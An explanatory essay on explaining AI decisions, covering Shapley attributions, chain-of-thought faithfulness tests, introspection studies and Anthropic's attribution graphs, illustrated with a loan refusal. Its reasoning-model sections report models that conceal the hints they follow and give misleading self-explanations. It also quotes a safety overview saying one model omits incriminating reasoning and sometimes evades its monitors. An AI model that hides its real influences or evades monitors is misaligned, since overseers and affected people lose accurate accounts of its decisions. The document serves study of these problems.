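Their alternative is to test the model directly. A user who wants to know what happens when a feature changes can change it and run the model, as often as necessary. One run would answer the refused applicant's question about her debt. In one calculation with ten features, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which the model was sensitive, with no false alarms. This assumes the output cannot change faster than the input, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

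*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proved that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions when some features are correlated, and that giving points to groups of features can solve this. In the loan example, the explanation could give points to "new job together with high debt" as a group, which would describe the network much better than two separate numbers.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reached a broader conclusion. It starts with all the models that could have produced a given output, and defines an explanation as informative if the models it doesn't rule out are less complex as a group, by a standard measure of how easily a group of models could fit random data. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for a decision tree that may be of any depth, as is a counterfactual for a model that could be any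 smooth function. Both become informative if the user also knows that the model is simple or that its output changes slowly.

They conclude that explanations of this kind, in their current form, could hardly satisfy Article 86 of the EU AI Act. That seems too strong when the explanation is for the affected person. An applicant may learn accurately from a counterfactual what would have happened to her without the debt, even if it reveals almost nothing about the model as a whole. The criticism is much stronger when an auditor wants to infer the model's general behaviour from a handful of explained cases.

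Günther and colleagues also suggest that a company could state how quickly the model's output can change, or give an explanation that holds for a whole range of similar cases. For instance, if the lender had checked, it could say that the refusal would stand for any debt above a certain amount. Without such additions, a company has a lot of freedom to choose what to show, and researchers have demonstrated that a dishonest company can make these explanations look harmless.

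### Language models

If the applicant writes a letter instead of filling in a form, and the lender uses a large language model to score it, the same methods apply in principle, but three things become harder.

The first is the number of combinations. Calculating exact Shapley values for an input with n separate parts requires the model's output for 2ⁿ versions of that input. That means four runs for two facts and just over a million for 20 words. A 100-word letter would take more than 10³⁰ runs, so engineers can only sample a tiny fraction of the combinations.

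Single words also carry little meaning alone. If the letter says "I have never missed a payment", removing "never" reverses the meaning of the sentence, and removing "payment" leaves a fragment unlike most of the text the model was trained on. Removing a whole sentence works better but raises the problem of the reference again, because the model may score a letter that does not mention debt differently from one that says the writer has none.

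Finally, the Shapley formula works only on numerical outputs, such as a score. For written advice, the lender must first decide how to measure the difference between two answers, and the explanation will depend on that measure. The model may also give different answers to the same letter, because most systems generate text partly at random.

That randomness undermines some of SHAP's guarantees. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the guarantees assume a model that always gives the same output for the same input. They work out which guarantees still hold in different versions of the method when the model is random, and find trade-offs between speed, closeness to the exact values and keeping the guarantees. If the letter scored 20 on one run and 24 on the next, a sentence that made no difference could receive points by chance. Averaging many runs would reduce this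 effect but require many more queries.

The usual answer to the first two problems is to split the input into larger parts. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes FeatureSHAP, which splits a request for code into meaningful segments, changes or removes only some of the possible combinations of them, and compares the resulting outputs. It usually needs far fewer runs than methods that work on single words or word fragments, but still takes considerable computation. The result also depends on how the engineer splits the text and compares the outputs.

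In one of its examples, two segments received over 78% of the total attribution. This suggests where a programmer should look first. But the method scales the shares to add up to 100% however well they describe the model, so the figure does not measure how much of what the model did is explained by the two segments.

*TokenShapley* (2025) addresses the narrower question of where in the supplied documents a particular word of the answer came from. It improved accuracy by 11–23% on two tests of this task. It avoids needing 2ⁿ runs by calculating exact Shapley values for a simpler model that compares each word with similar passages. The method is useful for checking a quotation or a figure against its source. But the values describe the simpler model, so they are only indirect evidence about how the language model produced the word.

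The most favourable recent assessment comes from finance. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applied Shapley values to language models that make predictions from financial text. It found that the values met several conditions based on expert knowledge, such as moving in the direction that financial reasoning would predict. It concluded that they are a reliable tool for interpreting these models, though the computation they require is a notable limitation. This is encouraging for narrow tasks where the output is a single prediction. But Shapley values can meet such conditions without answering an applicant's question, as when SHAP followed its own rules in giving the new job a value of 0.

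### Where these methods remain useful

These methods are most dependable when the model takes a short list of facts, returns a number or a category, and can be run as many times as the user needs. Credit scoring often meets these conditions. The lender can then report the scores an applicant would get after the changes that matter to them, instead of an attribution, once it has checked that those changes are possible. SHAP and LIME are reasonable tools for getting a general impression of a model and finding suspicious features, provided that someone then tests those features by changing them and running the model again.

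Direct tests of a language model work best on a specific question. The lender could replace "I started a new job in March" with "I have had the same job for ten years", run each version of the letter many times, and compare the average scores. If the average were 10 points lower with the new job, the lender would have good evidence that the sentence mattered in this letter. The lender could also change only the applicant's name to see whether a name associated with another ethnic group alters the result.

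The lender would not know whether the sentence would matter in a different letter, or why the model responded to it. The model might have associated a new job with unsettled income, or merely with the wording of letters from people who later failed to pay. Both associations would produce the same scores in this test, and the lender could tell them apart by changing the letter further only if it had already thought of both.

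## Explanations the model writes itself

A lender that scores letters with a large language model can also get a reason from the model itself. The reason can come from the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text the model writes before its answer, or from an explanation it writes afterwards when asked. Both are in ordinary language and need no extra software, so the lender may be tempted to use them in a refusal letter.

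*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers whose models or data used chain of thought also treated it as a way of making models interpretable. The share was higher in medical AI, at 16 of 42 papers.

Suppose the language model scores letters exactly as the neural network scored forms. Given a letter from an applicant with a new job and high debt, it writes that the debt is a serious risk, that the new job is an encouraging sign, and that the score is 20. The remark about the job is false, as it would have been for the network, but nobody could tell that from the text.

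### What training rewards

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. The chain of thought can therefore influence the answer that follows it, but an explanation written after the answer cannot. The model produces that explanation by continuing a text that contains the letter, the score and the question "Why?", and a different model given the same text could write something very similar.

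In the first stage of training, the model learns from text that people wrote, including many accounts of why lenders refuse loans, and picks up what a reason for a refusal normally sounds like. Those accounts contain nothing about how this model will score letters, and some may be unfaithful themselves, since people also invent reasons for their own decisions.

Later training does not correct this by itself. When developers reward correct answers, two chains of thought that end in the same correct answer earn the same reward, even if only one describes how the model reached it. When developers reward answers that people like, raters can judge only whether an explanation is plausible. A model can therefore become more accurate and persuasive without describing itself any better. For instance, a model asked how it added two numbers may describe the method taught in schools even though it calculated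 the sum differently.

### When the reasoning text does real work

For each piece of text, the model runs its input through a fixed number of layers, so it cannot finish a task in one pass if the task needs more successive steps than the layers allow. But it can write down an intermediate result and use it as input for the next step, splitting a long calculation into several short ones. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), from the Canadian AI institute Amii, describes this process, called chain of thought, as extending what language models can compute.

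Suppose the applicant's letter lists four loans with different payments. The model might write out the yearly cost of each loan, add up the costs and divide by her income. A mistake in one line would make the result wrong, so those lines are part of how the model reached it. But the model might not need any written steps to decide that the result deserves a score of 20. The same text can therefore contain a real calculation followed by an invented justification for the score.

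Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) truncated reasoning written by Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it, then checked whether the answer changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the answer's dependence on the reasoning varied greatly between tasks.

### The hint test

The usual test of a chain of thought plants an influence that the researchers know about and checks whether the text mentions it:

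1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, usually a wrong one.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model's answer changes to the hinted one.
4. Count how many of the reasoning texts in those cases mention the hint.

The lender could run its own version of this test by adding "The branch manager expects a score of 20" to letters that normally score 60. If the score fell to 20 and the model's written reasoning covered only the applicant's job, the reasoning would have left out what changed the score.

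Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to the commentary *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The feature changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention it. Those models are now old, and their developers had not trained them to reason at length.

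Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used six kinds of hint to test two reasoning models, which developers train specifically to write long chains of thought. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Further training that rewarded correct answers made mentions of the hints slightly more common, but the improvement then levelled off.

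Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions on academic subjects and five kinds of written hint. A hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases, and the model's reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to model size.

| Hint | What the model was given | Share of texts that mentioned it |
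|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that it chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A claim that a Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | An answer key in the question's technical labels | 69.9% |
| Grading | A claim that the automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | A claim that the answer comes from a stolen key | 79.4% |

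The rates are lowest for social pressure, a kind of influence that a lender's staff might introduce by accident, for example by mentioning an earlier refusal in the request.

These rates do not show that newer models have become more faithful than the two models Anthropic tested. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and DeepSeek-R1, the only model in both studies, scored 74.8% in his and 39% in Anthropic's. The rates also depend on the judging method. A second procedure, which combined keyword rules with a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% on the same cases. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%.

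Young also compared the reasoning text with the final answer, which is the part users normally read. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. He takes this as a sign that models suppress the information, but there may be a simpler explanation, since the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and did not ask for reasons. Either way, a customer who saw only the answer would usually not have learned about the hint.

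There is less evidence on why models fail to mention the hints they follow. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, ran the test on successive versions of OLMo-3, whose developers publish its intermediate stages. After training on example answers, the model followed hints most often, but its explanations were also the most likely to mention them. They often described working out the correct answer and then switching to the hinted one. After the next stage, which used pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the model followed fewer hints but left a larger share of those it followed unmentioned, typically giving a new argument for the hinted answer. A final stage of reinforcement learning did not restore the earlier rate of disclosure. This is what one would expect if training rewards convincing answers, although the study covers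 only one model family.

### What silence about a hint shows

The hint test measures whether a text mentions one known influence. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this is a poor measure of faithfulness because any readable account of a huge calculation must leave things out. A text that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false.

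The researchers first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where the hint test classed at least 80% of the texts as unfaithful, and then examined those texts in other ways. Replacing the whole text with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, so the model had been relying on the text. They also took reasoning that had been influenced by a professor's hint but didn't mention it, and attached it to the original question without the hint. This made the hinted answer more likely, so the text itself carried some of the hint's effect.

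In a third experiment, the models generated many reasoning texts for each question. With the professor's hint and 16 attempts, one model mentioned the hint in at least one text in close to 90% of cases. The other two did so in less than half. More attempts hardly helped when the hint was in the metadata or in visual marks.

Their automated judge was weak. Only 36% of the texts it classed as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the texts that mentioned the hint. They repeated two of their tests on texts that contained no words from the hint, and the conclusions held.

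They are right that omitting a hint does not prove deception, or even that the rest of the explanation is false. But if a manager's note lowered the refused applicant's score and the explanation discusses only her debt, she will contest the debt instead of the note, whether the explanation is unfaithful or merely incomplete. Even if one of 16 attempts produces an explanation that mentions the note, it does not help her if the lender sends one of the others.

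A company also can't simply switch to another measure. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) applied a standard faithfulness metric to explanations that didn't mention a hint that had changed the answer, and to explanations from questions the model had actually solved. On a set of multiple-choice maths questions, the metric wrongly rated the first group as more faithful for both models tested. The two groups came from different questions, which may partly explain this.

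### Hints that take work to use

A model can use a hint such as "the answer is B" without writing anything down. But if the hint is a puzzle that the model cannot solve in a single pass, it has to write out the solution, which should make the hint's influence visible. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in Google's Gemini models.

Dhoot and colleagues tested the idea on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using questions that each model could already answer. They measured how often a model followed a hint to a wrong answer without mentioning the hint, minus how often it chose that answer with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open models to 38 for GPT-5.5. For hints that required a calculation, GPT-5.5 fell to 5 points and most models came close to zero. Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints but almost always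 mentioned them. The experiment cannot show whether the other models failed to work out the hints or were less inclined to use them.

How difficult a task is depends on the model. Writing out the steps of a long multiplication raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Opus 4.8's by at most 12, because Opus could do most of these multiplications without written steps. A lender therefore cannot assume that test results for last year's model still apply to this year's.

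METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found even stronger results in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave models maths problems they could not solve alone, along with clues to the answers. When models had to reason in writing to use a clue, METR found plausibly unfaithful reasoning in only three of 21,272 runs.

METR deliberately used a relaxed definition. A text counted as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. In one of METR's examples, a model multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7, as the clue requires, but attributes the idea to a dream. The text still passes, because a reader can see what the model calculated. METR wanted to know whether a monitor could detect the use of a clue, and its automated detector caught 99.3% of such cases. An applicant needs more than this, because if the lender's model calculated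 a ratio correctly but gave a false account of where the figures came from, she could check the division and still not know which record to dispute.

### Reasons given on request

Hint experiments provide little evidence about ordinary explanations, where nobody has planted a hint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a model's explanation of one case helps a reader predict the model's answer in a similar case. This is close to the prediction test for the loan refusal.

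They took 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each model answered the first case and explained its answer, with the explanation sometimes before the answer and sometimes after it. Five other models then predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

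(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers predicted 70% of answers correctly without explanations and 79% with them, the score would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The real scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped readers more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information that an outsider cannot work out from the case and the answer.

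However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five readers predicted the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

The readers in that study were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) included human participants and found that explanations improved their predictions too. The explanations also made people more confident, which is a drawback when an explanation is misleading.

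The lender can instead ask the model for a counterfactual explanation, which is easier to check. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models on short texts. Larger models were much more likely to propose changes that reversed their own answers, but the researchers advise users to test such explanations rather than assume they are reliable. The lender can do that by having the model score the altered letter. If the model proposes removing the debt and then scores the new letter 60, the explanation is correct, however the model arrived at it.

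### Training models to describe themselves

If ordinary training does not reward accurate self-description, developers could reward it directly. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with and without a short hint and recorded its answers. They then trained a copy of the model to state whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be.

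The explanations matched the recorded results exactly in 8.9% of cases before this training and 83.4% after it. Before training, the model hardly ever predicted a change, although its answer changed in about half the cases. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached only 58.1% after the same training to explain Qwen. The researchers conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings. A model's advantage in explaining itself was smaller, 64% against 54%, when the models had to predict the effect of altering numbers inside the network.

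This is a large improvement, but on a narrow task. The lender could learn with more certainty whether a hint mattered by running the model again without it. Self-description would be most useful where there are too many direct tests to run, but there the 17% of wrong answers would be hard to find.

Models also change after release, which could make such training obsolete. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models on fixed explanations taken from earlier versions. The trained models' explanations often fitted their current behaviour better than the older behaviour they had learned from. When other training changed the behaviour at the same time, the explanations changed with it. This worked only while the training explanations remained close enough to the current behaviour. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language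 Models* (2025) found signs that training on one-word explanations may carry over to other styles.

### Tests of introspection

A model can make a true statement about itself without inspecting its own workings. It may correctly describe itself as a neural network, for example, because it learned this from its training text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore counts a self-description as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the internal state it describes, and could not have been worked out from the model's own output. The model must also represent internally that it is in that state, and his experiments give only indirect evidence that models do this.

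To test this, Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, planted known patterns in Claude models. He recorded the numbers inside the network while it processed text in capital letters, subtracted those for ordinary text, and added the difference to the network during an unrelated conversation. Then he asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the pattern.

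At the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail, and that they may have invented the extra details they gave about the experience.

The wording of the prompt can greatly affect what a model reports about itself. In Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues' *Latent Introspection* (2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied that anyone had planted a concept, and it detected only 0.3% of planted concepts. After it received a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9%, while its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The false alarm rate is essential because a model that always reported a planted concept would detect every one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore credits a model with introspective awareness only if it reports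 planted concepts more often when they are present than when they are absent.

These experiments show that some reports depend on what is happening inside the network, but they do not show that a model can explain a loan refusal. Naming one strong, artificial pattern is much simpler than reporting how debt and a new job combined to give a score of 20, and a lender could not rely on a method that usually fails even at the simpler task.

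### How readable the reasoning will remain

Reasoning text is useful only while developers keep it readable. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. In adversarial tests, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. The model's system card called the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

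OpenAI added that it had found no sign of hidden messages within ordinary-looking reasoning, and that keeping reasoning readable remains a core research goal. It also concluded that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. A company that passes such reasoning to customers has at least as much reason to want another source of evidence.

Future model designs may widen the gap. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers several times. In principle, this lets a model do more calculation before it writes anything, so fewer tasks would require written steps. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that no one could read the reasoning.

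Many users never see the full reasoning text. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, ChatGPT showed a summary instead, and Anthropic and Google later provided summaries for some Claude and Gemini models. A summary may leave out an influence that the original text mentioned, and it makes it harder for a lender to keep an accurate record of what the model wrote.

### What a company can claim about such a text

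If the lender has kept the original text, it can truthfully tell the applicant that the model wrote this text before giving her a score of 20. Calling the text the reason for her refusal is a much stronger claim, and the lender has to test it first.

The lender can start with the statements in the text. The model wrote that her debt was a serious risk, and letters without the debt average 60, so the lender can repeat that statement. The model also wrote that her new job was an encouraging sign, but the same letter with an older job averages 30, so the lender must drop or correct that statement. The lender can also compare any figures and sums in the text with her file, which may reveal a mistake even if the rest of the reasoning is invented.

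Omissions are harder to find because the lender would have to think of each influence the text might not mention, such as a clerk's note about an earlier refusal, before testing for it. The lender should therefore describe the factors it tested and avoid claiming that only those factors affected the decision.

A lender that skips the tests and sends the model's explanation as the reason for its decision also takes a legal risk, because a fluent explanation that names the wrong factor satisfies neither EU data protection law nor American credit law. Without tests, the lender can accurately say only that the model generated the explanation along with the score and that nobody has checked whether it is correct.

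## Explanations from inside the network

By altering letters, the lender can learn that a new job lowers an indebted applicant's score, but not whether the model associates the job with unsettled income or only with the way some borrowers write. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the computations inside the network.

Explanations from inside a network require the model's parameters and the numbers its layers produce for each input. Anthropic has both for its Claude models and has published some of the most detailed examples.

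### Why a neuron rarely stands for one idea

A neuron is one unit in a layer of the network. For each piece of text it outputs a number, its activity. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so trying to find the neuron that is active when a letter mentions debt usually fails. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, attribute this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron.

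Imagine a layer with two neurons that has to represent three ideas.

| Idea in the letter | Activity of neuron 1 | Activity of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New job | 1 | 0 |
| High debt | 0 | 1 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 is active for both a new job and missed payments, so nobody can tell from that neuron alone which of them the letter mentioned. The two neurons together distinguish the three ideas, except when a letter mentions both a new job and high debt, which also gives 1 and 1. If such letters are rare, the network loses little accuracy.

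### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity of the first as a short list of active features. Ideally, each feature stands for one idea. Engineers build one as follows:

1. They run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activity of one layer as a list of numbers, x, for each piece of text.
2. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero.
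3. It multiplies each active feature by a stored pattern and adds up the results to make a copy of the original activity, x̂.
4. Training adjusts the autoencoder's parameters to minimise the following sum over all the text:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is large when the copy is poor. The second grows with the number of active features, and λ sets how much accuracy the engineers will give up to have fewer of them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a related tool with a penalty that levels off as a feature becomes more active, so the total penalty is close to a count of active features.

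The penalty can also make an autoencoder list features that the letter doesn't contain, even when it copies the layer's activity perfectly. Suppose the refused applicant's letter gives an activity of 1 and 1 in the imaginary layer. An autoencoder could copy this perfectly with two features, "new job" and "high debt", or with one, "missed payments". The penalty favours the single feature, even if she has never missed a payment.

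Researchers don't specify which ideas the autoencoder should find, and its features come without names. They name a feature by looking at the passages where it is most active and the words it makes more likely. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes began with labels from an automated system, but generally found human labels more reliable.

People make mistakes too. When the researchers checked arithmetic features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they found that they had misread some when they relied on text examples alone. One feature that they thought detected any sum ending in 5 actually responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Nobody can check a feature labelled "unsettled income" as completely.

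Features may also be narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completed with the word "during". No feature was active for all twelve, so a label such as "say 'during'" would have been too broad for any single feature.

### Tracing a two-step question

A list of active features does not show how one leads to another. To trace those steps, Anthropic's researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of a layer's neurons instead of reconstructing its own input. Each feature can contribute to the predictions for several layers. The researchers then replaced Haiku's neurons with these features to build a replacement model that was easier to read. The largest version had 30 million features.

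Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might simply have memorised a similar sentence. To find out, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how active features influence one another and the answer:

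1. They ran the prompt and recorded which of the replacement features were active.
2. Wherever the replacement's numbers differed from Haiku's, they added an error term to make up the difference. The corrected version therefore gives exactly Haiku's output for this prompt.
3. They held Haiku's attention fixed. Attention is the part of a language model that moves information from one word's position to another's.
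4. They calculated how much each feature directly raised or lowered each later feature and the answer. These effects are the links in the graph.
5. They removed the features and links that had little influence on the answer. This usually cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about a fifth.
6. They named the remaining features and grouped those with similar roles by hand.

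In the finished graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital city. Together, the Texas and capital features lead to "Austin". The graph also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

### Checking a graph by changing the features

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. The researchers tested it by changing the corresponding activity inside Haiku. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku continued with something other than a capital.

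They then traced the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Haiku's answer depended on the intermediate step, because the prompt still contained "Dallas".

A similar experiment could help the lender. Suppose researchers found one feature for unsettled income and another for the wording typical of people who later failed to pay. If suppressing the first raised the applicant's score from 20 to 30 and suppressing the second left it unchanged, they would have good evidence that the model penalised her new job because it associated the job with unsettled income. They would still need repayment records to judge whether the penalty was justified.

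The checks are less strict than they may appear. Researchers often have to change features far more than any normal text would. In one experiment, Lindsey and colleagues had to raise the synonym features to six times their usual activity to make the model give a synonym instead of an opposite. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried a change at several layers and reported the layer with the largest effect. A successful test therefore shows that a group of features can influence the answer in the expected direction, but it doesn't confirm every link in the graph.

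### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The best-known comparison of a model's own explanation with its internal steps uses a simple sum. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features uses the numbers' approximate sizes to compute that the sum is near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. Haiku described the method schools teach, writing that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But the graph for that conversation contained the same features as before, with the approximate and last-digit routes running in parallel. The researchers suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned separately how to calculate them.

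Changing the features largely supported this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the approximate size and added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers showed that the two routes were largely separate but could not predict every result.

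Researchers can use the same tools to check whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a problem that required Claude to find the square root of 0.64. The researchers found a feature for the intermediate step, the square root of 64, which matched the written reasoning. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude's written reasoning described doing a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it inside the model. This result is weaker evidence than the first because the tools capture only part of the computation and could have missed the calculation.

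### A diagnosis traced inside the model

Lindsey and colleagues also tried a medical question, which is closer to what a hospital would want to explain. It described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. When prompted for one other symptom a doctor should ask about, Haiku suggested visual disturbances.

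The graph showed that her symptoms had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that did not appear in the question. Her pregnancy contributed most, followed by her blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were active too. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Haiku's most likely suggestion became loss of appetite, a common symptom of those other disorders.

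A doctor could use this explanation because it identifies the suspected diagnosis, the main facts behind it and an alternative. She could object if, for example, the blood pressure reading were wrong. Haiku's written reason also named pre-eclampsia, but she could not have known from the text alone that this reason was accurate and the one about carrying the 1 was not.

The researchers call the case simple, with textbook symptoms, and say that it does not justify relying on a model's medical answers without an expert. They also traced Haiku's suggestion to ask about chest pain in a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. That question would help distinguish two heart conditions, but the graph did not show whether Haiku suggested it for that reason.

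### How much the graphs leave out

The researchers chose the published examples from their successes. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

| Measure | Result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a satisfying account | About a quarter | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Reconstruction error (0% is a perfect copy) | 21.7%, with 235 features active on average per piece of text | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
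| Reconstruction error | 11.5%, with 88 features active | A small 18-layer research model |
| Replacement's most likely next piece of text matches the original's | 50% | The small research model |
| Human effort for a prompt of a few dozen words | A few hours | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

Ameisen and colleagues measured the 50% match with the replacement running without error terms. They used text that the original model had predicted correctly but without great confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. We can infer little from this figure about Haiku, whose replacement had a larger reconstruction error.

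Adding error terms makes the outputs match exactly, but it does not ensure that the replacement model computes them in the same way as the original. To test this, the researchers made the same changes in both models. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. The differences grew substantially over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable about nearby steps than about a long chain of them.

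A cross-layer tool can hide steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a tool that treated each layer separately found a chain of seven steps, all of them features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer tool merged these into the first layer. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but if features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other from layer to layer, as the first tool's results suggested, the graph doesn't show it.

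Readers must also choose between a manageable graph and a complete one. Ameisen and colleagues give each graph a completeness score, which measures how much of the influence on its important parts comes from features rather than unexplained error. A graph for completing one acronym scored 0.87 with 236 nodes, but only 0.58 after the researchers cut it to 27.

The method cannot answer some questions at all because it holds attention fixed. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the letter B to a feature that was active on the correct option, but it did not show how Haiku had recognised 1945 as correct. A graph for a loan letter might likewise show that the sentence about debt affected the score, but not why the model used that sentence rather than the one about savings.

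The method also works less well on unusual text. When the researchers scrambled the spelling of a request for malicious software, nearly everything in that part of the graph was unexplained error. For the same reason, a decision about an applicant who writes in broken English or an unusual format might be harder to explain, although nobody has tested this on loan letters.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

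These limits would matter less if the features were clearly useful in practice. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test in which they used sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Some of the requests were written to get around the model's safeguards. The main test used datasets and tricks that had not appeared in training.

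The researchers compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activity that engineers fit to labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. No single autoencoder feature could separate even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

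The team also fitted a probe to the autoencoder's copy of the activity. It did worse than a probe on the original, apparently because the copy had lost information about harmful intent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used simpler methods to match several apparent successes of autoencoders. The DeepMind team decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

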